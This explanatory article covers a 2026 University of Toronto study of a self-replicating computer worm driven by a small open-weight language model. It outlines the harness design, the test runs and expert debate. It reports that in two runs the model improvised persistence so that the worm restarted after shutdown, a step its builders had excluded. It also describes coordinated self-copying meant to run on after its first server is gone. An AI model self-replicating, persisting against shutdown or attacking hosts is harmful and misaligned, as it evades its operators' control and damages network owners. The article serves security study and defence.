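# The Toronto AI worm of June 2026

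## What was announced in June 2026

On 2 June 2026, six researchers led from the University of Toronto posted a preprint (a paper that its writers put online themselves) titled *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*. A computer worm is malicious software that copies itself from machine to machine without a person's help. Worms have existed for decades, but this one used a language model that anyone can download for free to examine each machine within reach and work out an attack to suit it.

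The prototype, the Toronto worm for short, ran only on an isolated test network of 33 simulated machines, all of which the team had deliberately left open to attack. Goldman (2026) reports in *A new AI-powered computer worm*, which Fortune published the next day, that in 15 week-long runs without any human guidance, the worm broke into nearly three quarters of the machines on average and started a working copy of itself on nearly two thirds.

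### Worms before this one

A host is any machine on a network, such as a server or a camera. To spread to a new host, a worm needs a vulnerability, which is a flaw or bad setting that lets an attacker in. Exploitation means using that vulnerability to gain control of the host. The Toronto team counted an exploitation only when the worm had administrator-level control, although a worm can often copy itself with less control. Replication is the last step, when a working copy of the worm starts on the new host.

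When a software maker learns of a flaw, it normally issues a patch, an update that removes the flaw. Most of the June coverage compared the Toronto worm to WannaCry, the standard example of what patches can do. In May 2017 WannaCry infected more than 300,000 machines in 150 countries through a single flaw in Windows, locked up their data and demanded ransom in bitcoin. Gizmodo's *'A Fundamentally New Threat'* wrongly describes the flaw as "promptly patched up" after the outbreak. Microsoft had issued the fix for its supported versions of Windows in March, two months earlier, and the victims were largely people and organisations that had not installed it. WannaCry could not infect a machine that had the update, and once enough machines had it, the worm ran out of machines to infect.

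NotPetya, which struck a month later, used the same Windows flaw, but it also collected passwords from the machines it had infected and used them to log in to others, so one unpatched computer could bring down a whole office of patched ones. A software update can't fix a password that works on too many machines. Security specialists call this kind of weakness a misconfiguration, meaning an unsafe setting or habit, such as a default or reused password. The Toronto team planted published software flaws on some hosts in its test network and misconfigurations on others.

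The Toronto worm differed from earlier worms such as Morris, Stuxnet and WannaCry in when the attack was chosen. The people who wrote those worms settled on every way in before release, so a defender who took the program apart could list the holes and close them. In the Toronto worm, the language model examined the target, then chose the attack and often wrote the code for it. Much of the press instead contrasted one flaw in old worms with many in this one, which is a little too neat. The Morris worm, which spread across the early internet in 1988, had several ways in, including password guessing. Stuxnet, which damaged Iranian nuclear centrifuges, carried four zero-days, flaws that attackers can use before the maker knows of them or has a fix.

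### Could a small, free model do it?

The team set out to test the assumption that an AI worm would have to rely on a model controlled by the model's maker. The most capable AI models run on their makers' own computers, and customers reach them over the internet, so the maker could refuse a worm's requests or close the account it used. Anyone can download an open-weight model's trained parameters, the numbers that training produces, and run the model on their own hardware. Nobody can then switch it off from outside, and a skilled user can remove its safety training. The training data can stay secret, and an attacker doesn't need it, so Live Science's *'You can't patch your way out of it'*, published on 25 June, was wrong to define an open-weight model as one whose training data is public.

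People had been reassured by the belief that freely available models were too weak to drive a self-replicating worm. Many experts assumed this, the New York Times reported in an article that also ran as The Star's *Scientists find way to supercharge dangerous computer ‘worms’ with AI* (2026). Research supported that view. Xiaoyang Chen and colleagues assessed 17 models in 2025 and found none that could carry an attack from start to finish against up-to-date defences. The Toronto team presents its result as a challenge to such assessments, and it does challenge them on the raw ability of small models. But the Toronto network had no active defences, so both findings can be true.

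A language model on its own only produces text. To break into anything, it needs a harness, the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and instructions. A model that can take actions and react to their results through such software is called an agent. The Toronto team took an unmodified open-weight model from 2025, small enough to run on a single GPU (the kind of processor that usually runs large AI models), and put its effort into the harness. The team was therefore testing a small model with a lot of careful engineering around it, rather than the model by itself, and it concluded that this combination could keep a worm going.

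The University of Toronto acknowledges in its account of the research that building such a worm still requires technical expertise. The model is free, but building the harness took a specialist team, which limits who could repeat the work.

### The spring of Claude Mythos

The paper appeared when people were already worried about hackers using AI. In April 2026, Anthropic had announced that its newest model, Claude Mythos, was too dangerous to offer to the public because hackers could use it to find and exploit security holes faster than ever before. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, the model could find more than ten thousand vulnerabilities in networks thought to be highly secure. Under the name Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave the model to about 40 organisations that maintain critical computer infrastructure so that they could repair their systems first. Within weeks, OpenAI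 shared its own restricted model, GPT-5.4-Cyber, with hundreds of organisations, and later with thousands. On 2 June, the day the Toronto preprint appeared, Anthropic said it would add another 150 organisations to Project Glasswing.

All of this depended on the idea that only a handful of models had dangerous hacking ability, and that their owners could decide who got access. No such arrangement covered the Toronto worm, because its model was already on the internet for anyone to download.

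Gary McGraw, who heads the Berryville Institute of Machine Learning, a nonprofit that works on AI security, told Goldman that the result was "bigger than Mythos in my view". He reasoned that a generic free model, working through one bug after another, had proved good enough to direct a worm. His point about access is hard to dispute, but the comparison is loose if it is about ability. Mythos alarmed people by finding zero-days, flaws that nobody knew about, in software that experts had gone over for years. The Toronto worm did not try to find any. It used known flaws and common misconfigurations that the team had put on the machines. The team replies that most real attacks work this way too, which is true, so the absence of zero-days matters less than it might seem.

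### The team and its funders

Jonas Guan led the research team and built the test environment and the containment that kept the worm inside it. Tom Blanchard and Hengrui Jia wrote the first version of the agent, and Hanna Foerster developed the part of the harness that selects the information the model receives at each step. These four share equal credit. Gabriel Huang worked out the sequence of stages the agent moves through. Nicolas Papernot, a professor of computer engineering at the University of Toronto, started and supervised the project and handled discussions with government bodies before publication. The six come from the University of Toronto, the Vector Institute (an AI research institute in Toronto), the University of Cambridge and the business-software company ServiceNow.

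Papernot's research group, CleverHans Lab, is a university lab based at the University of Toronto and the Vector Institute. Live Science mistakenly described the worm as the joint work of the university and "cybersecurity firm CleverHans". The lab had no product to sell through the announcement.

Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic funder, provided part of the money. Another part came from a grant by NSERC, Canada's public funder of science and engineering research, in partnership with ServiceNow and Defence Research and Development Canada, the government's military research agency. The researchers say they do not speak for the agency or the government. Papernot also holds a Canada CIFAR AI Chair, a research post at the Vector Institute.

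### How the news travelled

The preprint and an explanatory post on the lab's website went up on a Tuesday night, and the New York Times had the story first. The newspaper evidently had some notice, since its photographer took Papernot's portrait on campus the day before. The article opened by describing a worm "capable of targeting any known flaw in the world's computers", which goes well beyond the evidence. Even on a network where every machine had at least one planted weakness, the worm failed to take over about a quarter of the machines.

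Fortune and Scientific American followed with articles on 3 June. In Scientific American's *Scientists just built a powerful AI computer worm*, David Lie called the work a "wake-up call". In the New York Times article, he also argued for wider access to Mythos so that more defenders could use it. Lie had reviewed the paper and did not help build the worm, but he is not fully independent because he is a professor at the same university. Gizmodo suggested in a headline the same week that the worm "might be unstoppable", although its article reported that the worm needs about five days to infect half of a small test network.

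Coverage became more cautious as specialists read the paper. The Hacker News (2026), a security trade publication, discussed it alongside earlier research on AI worms and noted that the team had built the prototype without any means of hiding. In Live Science's long article of 25 June, two of the three outside experts quoted warned against reading too much into the result. In July, Cheek (2026) called the worm a confirmation rather than a breakthrough in a TechRadar opinion piece, *Autonomous AI worms mark a new era of adaptive cyberattacks*.

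The Toronto work came back into the news in October. *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026), a study from Anthropic, cited the Toronto paper as prior work and reported that small models might be only months away from copying themselves across cheap household devices. In *Hackers’ new weapon could soon hide in your smart home*, Vennavally-Rao (2026) went back to Papernot for a reaction. He was not surprised, and said researchers had known for some time that AI makes a new kind of worm possible.

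### What people disagree about

Nobody in this coverage doubts that the prototype spread through its test network, but there is disagreement about what that means for patching and for attackers' costs. Tom Vazdar, a professor of AI and cybersecurity, told Live Science that updates cannot stop a worm of this kind, while Bob Hutchins, who teaches AI strategy, gave the same publication the usual advice to patch promptly and use strong passwords. The team says each new infection costs the attacker nothing because the worm runs its model on its victims' GPUs, but that claim depends on how many victims have a suitable GPU.

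The test network had no active defences and no segmentation, the practice of dividing a network so that one compromised host can reach only a few others. Jamieson O'Reilly, founder of the security company Dvuln, told Goldman that the controls and monitoring companies have "could dramatically alter outcomes". How much harm such a worm could do outside the laboratory depends largely on whether he is right. Dan Lahav, who runs the AI security company Irregular, expects a wide gap between laboratory results and real damage, partly because AI systems are clumsy and set off alarms. Papernot told the New York Times that only a perfectly secure system would be safe, and that no such system is currently feasible.

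The University of Toronto believes its researchers were the first to show that publicly available models can power a worm that adapts as it spreads. That claim is also disputed, and its significance depends on what counts as a worm. The team withheld the name of the model and much of the harness so that the paper would not serve as a blueprint. This also makes the work harder for other researchers to check, and it is still unclear whether publishing even the redacted version was wise.

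## How the worm worked, as far as its builders disclosed

Only an outline of the Toronto worm's design is public. The worm began each run on a single machine, with no map of the network and no information about the hosts' operating systems or weaknesses. The team gave it the goal of taking control of as many hosts as possible.

### Three tasks on every host

On each host the worm had to find a weakness, gain control and start a copy of itself. To find a weakness, it looked at what the host offered to the rest of the network, such as a login page or a shared folder, and guessed what might be open to attack. To gain control, it had to use that guess to get administrator-level access, which often took more than one step because the first way into a machine may give an attacker only an ordinary user's rights. It then copied its program to the host, installed the other software it needed and started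 the new copy, which repeated the three tasks from there.

The team divided these tasks into eight stages with one goal each, separating steps that the model had mixed up during development. For example, when the model tried to enter a host and raise its access rights at the same time, it used methods that make sense only after entry.

Between stages, ordinary program code checked whether the worm had reached the goal. Without that check, the model could continue as if it controlled a host it had never entered. The team also capped the number of steps in each stage so that the worm would eventually leave a difficult host and try another.

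### What the model did and what the harness did

A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, and breaking into computers produces a lot of text, most of it useless. The team says that a simple version of the agent, with one general instruction and free use of its tools, failed quickly because output from the machines crowded out everything else and the model lost track of its task.

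In the finished worm, the model still made the decisions, but the harness controlled what the model read before each one and split each decision into several separate questions. For instance, one answer gave a plan, and another compared that plan with the record of what had already failed. The model tended to persist with approaches that could not work, so after several rounds without progress, the harness made it drop its current guess and form a new one.

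The harness also served as the worm's memory. It kept notes on the network as a whole, on each host and on each suspected weakness, and gave the model only the notes relevant to the current decision. A password found early in an attack was therefore still available dozens of steps later, long after the original text was no longer in the model's context.

Small open-weight models also make many mistakes when they write exact code, so the team wrote its own routines for tasks that come up on nearly every host and for turning common error messages into short, plain statements the model could use.

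The model kept making mistakes when it tried to install the worm on unfamiliar systems, so the team wrote routines in advance to do most of that work. The model took over when a routine failed, for example because the host denied a permission or lacked a component. The worm replicated without human help, but people had written most of the copying procedure beforehand, as with earlier worms.

### Composing an attack for each target

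A worm that uses a language model can interpret an unexpected reply from a host, revise its guess and try something nobody wrote down in advance. A longer list of prepared attacks would not have made earlier worms this adaptable. Security testers have long had software libraries of ready-made attacks, and a programmer could write a worm that tries them one after another. But that worm could make only the checks its author had thought of, and could not work out what an unexpected reply meant.

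This matters most for misconfigurations. A published software flaw comes with a public description and often sample code, which the worm had to adapt to the version and settings of the machine it was attacking. Two companies can make the same basic configuration mistake in ways that look nothing alike, so without such material the model had to build an attack from its general understanding of that kind of mistake.

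People had still prepared much of the material the model used. The harness contained guidance notes on different kinds of weakness, and it added a note to the model's input when the evidence suggested that kind. It could also search a store of documented vulnerabilities, including some published after the model's training had ended. Fortune attributed the worm's success to its use of "reasoning", which is fair for the individual attacks but leaves out this preparation.

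### Did small models lack knowledge or reasoning?

The team built the harness on the hypothesis that small models had done badly at hacking more from a lack of knowledge than from weak reasoning. A small model has less room to store facts, so it may have only a vague record of the flaws in a particular version of a program. If missing knowledge is the main problem, a harness can look up the facts and give them to the model when it needs them. Weak reasoning would be much harder for a harness to fix.

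The team's paper names and disputes several earlier evaluations. Those evaluations found that the models performed poorly, but mostly did not attribute this to a lack of knowledge.

One of them is Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), by Xiaoyang Chen and colleagues. It covered 18 models, although the Toronto paper counts 17. The lab tested each model's knowledge of computer security, then gave it up to five attempts at each of 15 simulated attack scenarios. An open-weight, 32-billion-parameter model from Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 family scored 88% and 91% on two of the knowledge tests and zero on the attacks. Most of the other open-weight models also scored zero on the attacks, including one more than ten times as large. The lab concluded that as attacks become more realistic, the bottleneck shifts from knowledge to applied reasoning.

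This counts against the Toronto hypothesis but doesn't refute it, because many of the questions in those knowledge tests were multiple-choice. A model can pick the right answer from a list without being able to supply the exact detail an attack needs.

The Shanghai result also conflicts with the Toronto one more directly than it first appears, because the Toronto paper's one-line summary combines two separate tests by Shanghai AI Lab. In one, no model got past a well-configured firewall. In the other, the models had to break into one part of a network and use that position to reach the next. None finished, though a few took the first machine before stalling. The absence of active defences in Toronto therefore cannot explain the whole disagreement. The network layout may explain some of it, since every Toronto host could reach every other directly. The harness is the other obvious candidate.

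OpenAI tried harder to bring out what an open-weight model could do. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) took a model the company was preparing to release, trained away its refusals and then trained it further on hacking puzzles. On five simulated networks, both this model and a stronger closed model used for comparison scored zero unless the researchers gave them hints.

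Wallace and colleagues attributed most of the failures to general problems with working as an agent. The model misjudged time limits, mishandled its tools and gave up too soon on promising approaches. It could search the web, but 74% of the time it did not try, and searching produced something useful only 4% of the time. Access to knowledge made little difference by itself. The Toronto harness selected relevant material and inserted it, rather than leaving the model to decide whether to look things up. Wallace and colleagues also acknowledged that their harness was simple and that more structured ones had improved results in other studies.

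A third disputed evaluation, *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025), has less bearing on small open-weight models because it tested a closed Google model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, instead. The model solved 11 of 50 hacking challenges. It made simple errors in its commands, fell back on generic strategies and got stuck trying small variations of the same idea. The Toronto team met much the same problems and used packaged routines and forced changes of approach to deal with them.

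Researchers had not agreed on a diagnosis before the worm appeared either. *Enhancing Linux Privilege Escalation Attack Capabilities of Local LLM Agents* (2026), a study of small models on one part of the hacking process, reviews earlier explanations. One group blamed missing knowledge and an inability to give instructions in the required format, while another blamed weak reasoning and exploration.

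The knowledge hypothesis, taken narrowly, looks doubtful. Much of the Toronto harness kept notes, enforced an order of work and stopped the model from repeating itself, none of which supplied knowledge. When the worm's attacks failed, the cause was usually faulty code rather than a lack of information about the weakness. Running the worm without its reference material but with the rest of the harness would help separate the two explanations.

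The team's broader claim, that a model's hacking ability depends heavily on the harness around it, has better support. *Incalmo* (Singer, Lucas and colleagues, 2025), from Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic, had already reported the same finding. It describes a system in which a language model only planned an attack, in broad terms, and specialised software agents carried it out. In tests on 40 simulated networks of 22 to 50 hosts, the system reached at least one important machine or set of data in 37 networks, while the best conventional set-up, using the same model, did so in 3. Smaller models also succeeded in most networks, and the paper concludes that the system's design mattered more than the model's size.

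*Incalmo* does not establish whether a worm could work, however. Its main results came from commercial models, which had to reach only one important machine. That is easier than taking over most of a network and starting copies there. Singer and colleagues also tried the open-weight models DeepSeek and Llama 3 in conventional set-ups and found that they could not follow instructions or run commands correctly. The Toronto result goes further because the team combined a small open-weight model with an elaborate harness and added self-copying.

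### Sharing GPUs and findings

Most devices on a network are too weak to run even a small language model of this kind, so the team designed the worm in two tiers. A captured host with a suitable GPU would run the model itself. A captured camera or office computer without one would run only the lighter parts of the worm, send queries to a GPU host and act on the answers. A camera could then serve as a base for attacking neighbouring devices. On the lab's website, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues argue in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* that this puts any networked device within the worm's reach.

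The worm needed a working model before it had captured any machines, so the team assumed that the attacker already held some GPU machines outside the target network, taken at an earlier stage of the spread. As the worm captured GPU hosts inside the network, the work of running the model was meant to shift to them. If one host became overloaded or went offline, the others would take over its requests. The team tested parts of this arrangement separately, but not all of it together.

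*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), an outside study of hidden threats in AI agents, identifies this feature as important because a worm that had spread widely enough might keep running after its original attacker or first server was gone. That would make it harder to stop than malware controlled from one central machine. It would still need to reach at least one GPU host, because a copy on a camera that lost contact with all of them would have no model to choose its next move.

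The copies also coordinated their attacks. Before attacking a host, a copy reserved it so that no other copy would attack it at the same time, and each new copy received a list of the remaining targets. A copy that found a password shared it with the rest, and another copy could use it on a different machine moments later.

Having many copies also made up for the unreliability of each one. A language model can respond differently to the same problem each time, so after one copy failed to break into a host, another might succeed with a better approach.

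### What the team left out

The team built the worm without any means of hiding. It did not encrypt its messages, change the appearance of its code to escape antivirus software, erase its traces or disguise its use of a host's computing power. Guan and colleagues say they left these features out to limit the risk of misuse. They also kept the worm from using any commercial AI accounts or rented computing power it might find on captured machines, to show that it did not need them.

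The team also deliberately left out of the harness any means of persistence, the ability to survive a restart or an attempt at removal. In two runs the model improvised it anyway, setting the worm to start again after being shut down, and the team removed the arrangement each time.

The team argues that a future attacker could use the same model to devise ways of avoiding detection. This is plausible, and the two cases of improvised persistence offer some support, but surviving a shutdown is a different skill from avoiding detection. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* calls the experiment "stronger evidence for autonomous adaptation than for covert operation". The two-tier design might make hiding harder, because the worm queried the model hundreds of times for each target, and a host without a GPU would have to send every query over the network.

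## What the fifteen test runs found

The Toronto team tested the worm on FakeCorp, a network of 33 virtual machines (simulated computers that run as software on a real one). The team set up 15 copies of this network, released the worm in each copy from one extra machine, and left it alone for seven days.

### The test network

Twenty-five of the 33 hosts ran Linux, four ran Windows, and four imitated smaller devices: a printer, a camera, a smart-home gateway and an industrial sensor. Five of the Linux hosts simulated machines with GPUs, but the worm's model ran on a shared pool of GPUs that the team provided.

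The team planted at least one weakness on each host, chosen from three public catalogues: the US government's list of flaws that attackers have exploited, a ranking of common weaknesses in web applications, and a collection of methods that intruders use once they are inside a network. One Windows host had the flaw that WannaCry exploited in 2017. A Linux host had the flaw that intruders used that year to steal data from the credit-reporting company Equifax. Three others had flaws that became public in April and May 2026, after the model's training had ended.

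The hosts also differed in how much help the worm got. It could get into five of them only with a password that it first had to find on another machine. On at least two, the team supplied an ordinary user's login, so the worm only had to gain administrator rights.

The network had no segmentation or active defences, and it was full of weak machines. Guan and colleagues acknowledge that filling it with weak machines was artificial, since a real company's network would also contain well-secured ones. The runs measured how well the worm broke into vulnerable hosts, not how well it could find a few of them among many secure ones.

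All 15 copies of the network had the same hosts and weaknesses, so repeating the test showed how much the outcome depended on chance, but not how the worm would do on a different network. The team had also tried earlier versions of the worm on at least some of these hosts and designed parts of the harness around failures it saw during development, so the worm might do somewhat worse on a network its builders had never seen.

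### Checking the worm's own records

Each copy of the worm sent a record of its actions to a central database. The team could not rely on those records alone, because the worm's own code sent them, and the worm sometimes rewrote its code when an attack failed.

After each run, a separate script logged in to every host with the team's own credentials and searched for running copies of the worm, remote-access software it had installed, and logs left by copies that had since stopped. Another program connected to the remote-access software from outside the host and tested whether that software had administrator rights. The published results for control and replication include only cases where the worm's records and the outside checks agreed.

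This makes the counts of controlled hosts and working copies fairly reliable. The evidence is less reliable on whether the worm had correctly identified a weakness, because it described its guesses in free text that rarely matched the team's labels, and the team had another language model compare the two. A language model also decided why each failed attack had failed, choosing from a fixed list of reasons by majority vote. In describing this method, the team doesn't mention any comparison with human judgements.

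### How far the worm spread

In an average run, the worm correctly identified the planted weakness on almost all hosts (31.3), took control of 23.1 and started a working copy on 20.4. On about eight hosts, it found the weakness but could not exploit it. Copying failed on fewer than three more, and the team had written most of the copying procedure in advance. These averages exclude one extra run in which the worm found administrator passwords that the team had packed with it by mistake.

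The worm captured between 12 and 27 hosts per run, and at least 22 in twelve of the fifteen, according to Guan and colleagues' diagrams of each run. The paper's main illustration, which the team describes as "a representative run", shows the run with 27, the highest count. The number of captured hosts typically varied by about four between runs, so fifteen runs are enough to estimate the average for this network to within roughly two hosts either way.

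The team also counted generations, the number of hops from the starting machine. The average run reached about five, and two runs reached seven. To reach a fifth generation, a copy on a captured host had to find, attack and take over another host, and the new copy had to do the same, several times in succession. If every copy had come directly from the starting machine, the experiment would have shown only that one well-prepared attacker could install a program in many places.

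The worm was slow, however, taking about five days to reach half the network. The team attributes this to the hundreds of queries to the model that each target required. The team does not say whether "half" refers to hosts under control or hosts with a working copy. Working copies fit better, because the team reports that the spread slowed over time, and it would not have slowed if the worm had controlled 16 or 17 hosts after five days and 23 after seven.

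The Toronto worm's early growth was also unusual because it was roughly linear. A conventional worm normally spreads faster and faster at first, because every new copy also attacks. The team explains why growth slowed later, when mostly difficult hosts remained, but not why it didn't accelerate earlier. One possible reason is that all the copies in a run shared limited computing power, so doubling the copies did not double the number of attacks.

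### Seventy per cent, not 73.8

The worm controlled an average of 23.1 of the 33 hosts, or 70.0% of the network. Guan and colleagues mistakenly report 73.8%, which is the figure that dividing 23.1 by 31.3, the number of hosts on which the worm had identified the weakness, gives. The replication figure in the same sentence of the paper, 61.8%, is correct because the team divided by all 33 hosts. The error also appears in the copy of the paper on the lab's website.

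Goldman repeated the paper's mistaken implication that the worm broke into nearly three quarters of the machines on the network. The Hacker News described the 23.1 hosts as roughly three quarters of those the worm "actively targeted", which is closer but still wrong, since the worm could target a host without ever identifying its weakness. Goldman also wrote that the worm set up "a permanent presence" on nearly two thirds of the machines, but the team had counted working copies, which had no built-in means of persistence.

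A separate error made the worm look slightly less successful than it was. The team set up one host incorrectly in ten of the 15 runs, so the worm could not exploit it. Excluding those ten cases, the worm took over about 71% of the hosts it could have taken.

The correct figure for the network as a whole is 70%, not "nearly three quarters". The difference is little more than one host per run, and it hardly changes how worrying the result is.

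### Where the attacks failed

The averages per run hide how often individual attacks failed, because the worm could return to a host. The team counted an attempt each time one copy of the worm took on one host. Across all 15 runs, Guan and colleagues give these numbers in their diagram of the attack process:

| Result | Attempts | Share of the row above | Share of all attempts |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
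| Started an attempt | 954 | – | 100% |
| Identified the planted weakness | 785 | 82% | 82% |
| Gained administrator control | 346 | 44% | 36% |
| Started a working copy | 306 | 88% | 32% |

The worm gained control in 36% of all attempts, and in 44% of those in which it had identified the weakness. The team's text wrongly describes the 44% figure as the success rate "over all attempts", and The Hacker News likewise reported that individual attempts succeeded about 44% of the time.

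The worm failed to identify a weakness 169 times, usually because it settled on the wrong one. In 76 of these cases it proposed common web weaknesses that the host did not have. In another 54 it found the right service but did not examine it closely enough to see what was wrong.

Far more attempts failed at the next stage. In 66% of those 439 failures, the worm had chosen a suitable attack but wrote faulty code. Often the fault was a simple syntax error. Sometimes the worm used the wrong settings for a ready-made tool, or completed the separate steps of an attack but failed to join them together. In another 25%, it had identified the kind of weakness to look for but could not find the exact place to attack.

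The team concludes that the model was better at choosing attacks than at carrying them out, and expects newer models to make fewer such errors. Better code would help, but it might not turn all of those failures into successes, because a worm that gets past one mistake may run into another obstacle later.

Success rates also varied with the type of attack. Once the worm had identified the weakness, it gained control in 72% of attempts to raise its privileges on a Linux machine and 63% of attacks on network services. The rate was 49% for web applications and about 34% for both Windows machines and attacks with reused passwords. The team averaged these rates across hosts so that difficult hosts, which attracted many failed attempts, did not count for more than easy ones.

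These comparisons rest on few machines. The Windows category contains three hosts and the password category two, so one unusually hard host could account for much of the difference. The web category has 14 hosts, but they include both the easiest and the hardest on the network.

Comparing published flaws with more general weaknesses is more informative, because it uses results from more of the network. The general weaknesses included misconfigurations and unsafe code in web pages the team had written for the test. Once the worm had identified a weakness, it succeeded 52% of the time against published flaws and 55% against general ones. General weaknesses come without sample attack code, so the similar rates are good evidence for the team's central claim that the worm could devise attacks to suit its target, though with help from the guidance notes in its harness.

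### How much retrying helped

The rows of a per-host table add up to 337 successes in 996 attempts, or 34%, whereas the team's diagram shows 346 successes in 954. The incorrectly set-up host cannot explain the gap. The table leaves out the ten runs in which that host was unexploitable, so it should show fewer attempts than the diagram, but it shows more.

In 26 of its 33 rows, the table also lists a success rate higher than the row's own counts give. For example, it lists 13 successes in 18 attempts as 81.2%, when the correct figure is 72.2%. None of the listed rates is too low. They would all be right if the team had left about 120 attempts out of the calculation, but the paper does not mention leaving any out. The figures below use the counts, not the listed rates. Whether or not those attempts are counted, the worm gained control a little over a third of the time.

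A one-in-three chance sounds too low to take over most of a network, but retries make a large difference. Suppose that every attempt on every host had a 34% chance of success, regardless of what had happened before. The chance of three failures in a row would be 0.66 × 0.66 × 0.66, or about 29%, so three attempts would succeed 71% of the time. (Anyone who took the 44% figure for the success rate of all attempts would get 82%.)

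That 71% is almost exactly the share of the network the worm controlled. The number of attempts also fits. A worm that stopped after its first success on a host, or after three failures, would average about 2.1 attempts per host, and the table's figures work out to about two per host in each run.

Some hosts were far harder to take over than others, so the agreement between the averages is a coincidence and doesn't show that the worm needed three tries at each machine. The worm took over one host in all 15 of its attempts, once in each run. On another it succeeded once in 54 attempts. If every attempt had a 34% chance of success, one success or none in 54 attempts would occur less than once in a hundred million times.

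The worm skipped hosts it already controlled, so each success in the table should come from a different run. This makes it possible to sort the hosts by how many runs they fell in:

| Runs in which the worm took control | Hosts | Attempts | Successes | Success per attempt |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 13 to 15 | 15 | 303 | 206 | 68% |
| 8 to 11 | 11 | 376 | 108 | 29% |
| 1 to 5 | 6 | 310 | 19 | 6% |
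| Incorrectly set-up host (5 valid runs) | 1 | 7 | 4 | 57% |

The worm took over nearly half the hosts in almost every run, usually on the first or second attempt. Retrying mattered most for the eleven hosts of medium difficulty. A single attempt on one of these succeeded 29% of the time, but the worm eventually took them over in about two thirds of the runs. It took over the host with the WannaCry flaw, one of these eleven, in eight of the 15 runs.

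Retrying achieved little on the six hardest hosts, which took up almost a third of all the worm's attempts and produced 6% of its successes. The worm compromised one of them, the host with the Equifax flaw, only once in 54 attempts, although the flaw had been public for nine years. Another was a Windows machine for which the team had supplied an ordinary login, yet the worm gained full control of it in only four runs.

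The attempts were also not independent of each other. A later copy could have a password that an earlier one lacked, which would improve its chances. But every copy used the same model and could make the same kind of mistake on the same host. An earlier attack could also have damaged the target and made it harder to exploit, though the team attributed only three failures to this.

Guan and colleagues are right that, for the middle group, having many copies made up for each one being unreliable. But the worm broke into two of the hardest hosts only once each in 15 week-long runs. At that rate, a worm would have to keep attacking either host for about 15 weeks, on average, to get in.

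With more time, the worm's later attempts would probably have succeeded less often, because hosts that survive three attempts tend to be the harder ones. Based on the success rates of the three main groups in the table, a fourth attempt would have about a 19% chance of success, compared with 34% for a first attempt. Six attempts per host would capture about 83% of the network, compared with 92% if all hosts were equally hard. These estimates are rough, since sorting hosts by their results tends to exaggerate the differences between them.

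## Two readings of the result

The worm took over 70% of a deliberately weak network in a week, a result that can support two quite different conclusions. The Toronto team concluded that it had found a new class of threat, while several outside specialists thought the team had produced a useful warning from an easy test. The two camps disagree less than the headlines suggested, and some experts on opposite sides said nearly the same thing.

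### A new class of threat

Guan and colleagues start from the effort needed to attack each additional machine. A skilled intruder can tailor an attack to a company's systems, but this takes so much expert time that intruders have concentrated on valuable targets. A conventional worm takes its author almost no extra effort per victim, but it can enter only machines with the weaknesses its author chose beforehand. The team argues that AI-driven worms "collapse this trade-off" because the program tailors each attack itself. A small firm that nobody would have bothered to attack by hand then becomes worth attacking, if only as a base for reaching others.

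The worm's similar success rates against general weaknesses and published flaws suggest that it could tailor its attacks, as this argument claims. There is little evidence for the argument's other claim, that it could do this on the scale of a conventional worm. It started about 20 copies in a week, whereas WannaCry hit hundreds of thousands of machines within days.

The team also argues that nobody can switch the worm off from outside, because it doesn't depend on any AI company's service. None of the sceptics quoted in the press disputed this, and Bob Hutchins, one of the most critical, pointed out that an attacker can easily strip the safety training from a free model. But the owner of an infected network can still disconnect machines, block traffic and change passwords to stop the worm.

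Guan and colleagues anticipated the complaint that their test was easy. In their view, the limits of the test show how immature the prototype is but "do not constrain the threat class it instantiates". They argue that devising attacks, self-copying and running on captured machines combine into a self-sustaining process, however limited the present model is. However, the main test runs did not combine all three, because the worm's model ran on GPUs that the team provided. A class of threat can also be real and still do little harm if ordinary defences stop most such worms, and the test's limits matter a great deal when judging whether they would.

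The public statements went further than the paper. Nicolas Papernot said in the University of Toronto's *U of T researchers demonstrate AI worm could target any online device* that the finding "catapults us into a new era of cybersecurity" and that "no system is immune to this threat". The lab's website claims only that there is "no single defence", which leaves open that several ordinary defences together would work. Guan and colleagues write on the same page that even basic segmentation would substantially limit the worm's reach. The experiment can't support the claim that no system is immune, because the team did not test the worm on a well-secured one.

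The team has an interest in people taking the threat seriously because its lab is now developing countermeasures, and the university's announcement promotes the university as the perfect place for that work. These interests are a reason to prefer the paper's wording to the announcement's, but not to distrust the measurements, which the team checked against the machines themselves.

Gary McGraw, who had no part in the project, called the result "bigger than Mythos". He based this view more on the model's persistence than on its brilliance, telling Goldman that it "just sort of grinds relentlessly, looking for bugs". The test results partly support him, since retrying helped on hosts of medium difficulty but achieved little on the hardest ones.

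McGraw compared the moment to the Morris worm of 1988, which shocked people on the early internet into taking security seriously. He said most security staff already know what to do, but their employers don't pay for enough of it. He praised the Mythos project because "people spent literally millions of dollars finding and fixing bugs", and hoped the worm would lead everyone else to do the same. McGraw has written books on building secure software, so the result fits a case he was already making.

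David Lie, the University of Toronto professor who reviewed the paper, used the phrase "wake-up call" to make a milder claim than it suggests. He told Scientific American that the work gives researchers a reason to develop countermeasures "sooner rather than later". He also called the technology "dual use", since AI that finds weaknesses for a worm can also find them for the people who repair them. Lie considers the worm especially dangerous because "it can learn", but it learned only in a limited sense. Its copies kept notes and shared passwords, while the model did not change during the runs.

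Some support came from people who build similar tools. Gadi Evron runs the AI security firm Knostic and helped create RAPTOR, an open-source harness for finding flaws and writing attacks. In CSO Online's *AI worm prototype shows attackers don't need Mythos* (2026), he said that older models with a good harness can approach or even beat Mythos, depending on the task. Daniel dos Santos, head of research at the security company Forescout, told the same publication that many available models "are already good enough" with the right harness. A Forescout study earlier that year found that open-weight models had improved a lot, but that versions small enough for a single GPU still did poorly at finding and exploiting flaws. Both men work for companies that sell protection against such attacks, but they also know from practice how much a harness can add.

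### A useful warning from an easy test

Michael Agee, an adjunct professor of information technology at Trinity Washington University, told Live Science that the worm was "at best a lab-based proof of concept in a target-rich test environment". In his view, the paper shows that the approach is possible, but not that the worm would spread reliably through a company network with even minimal defences.

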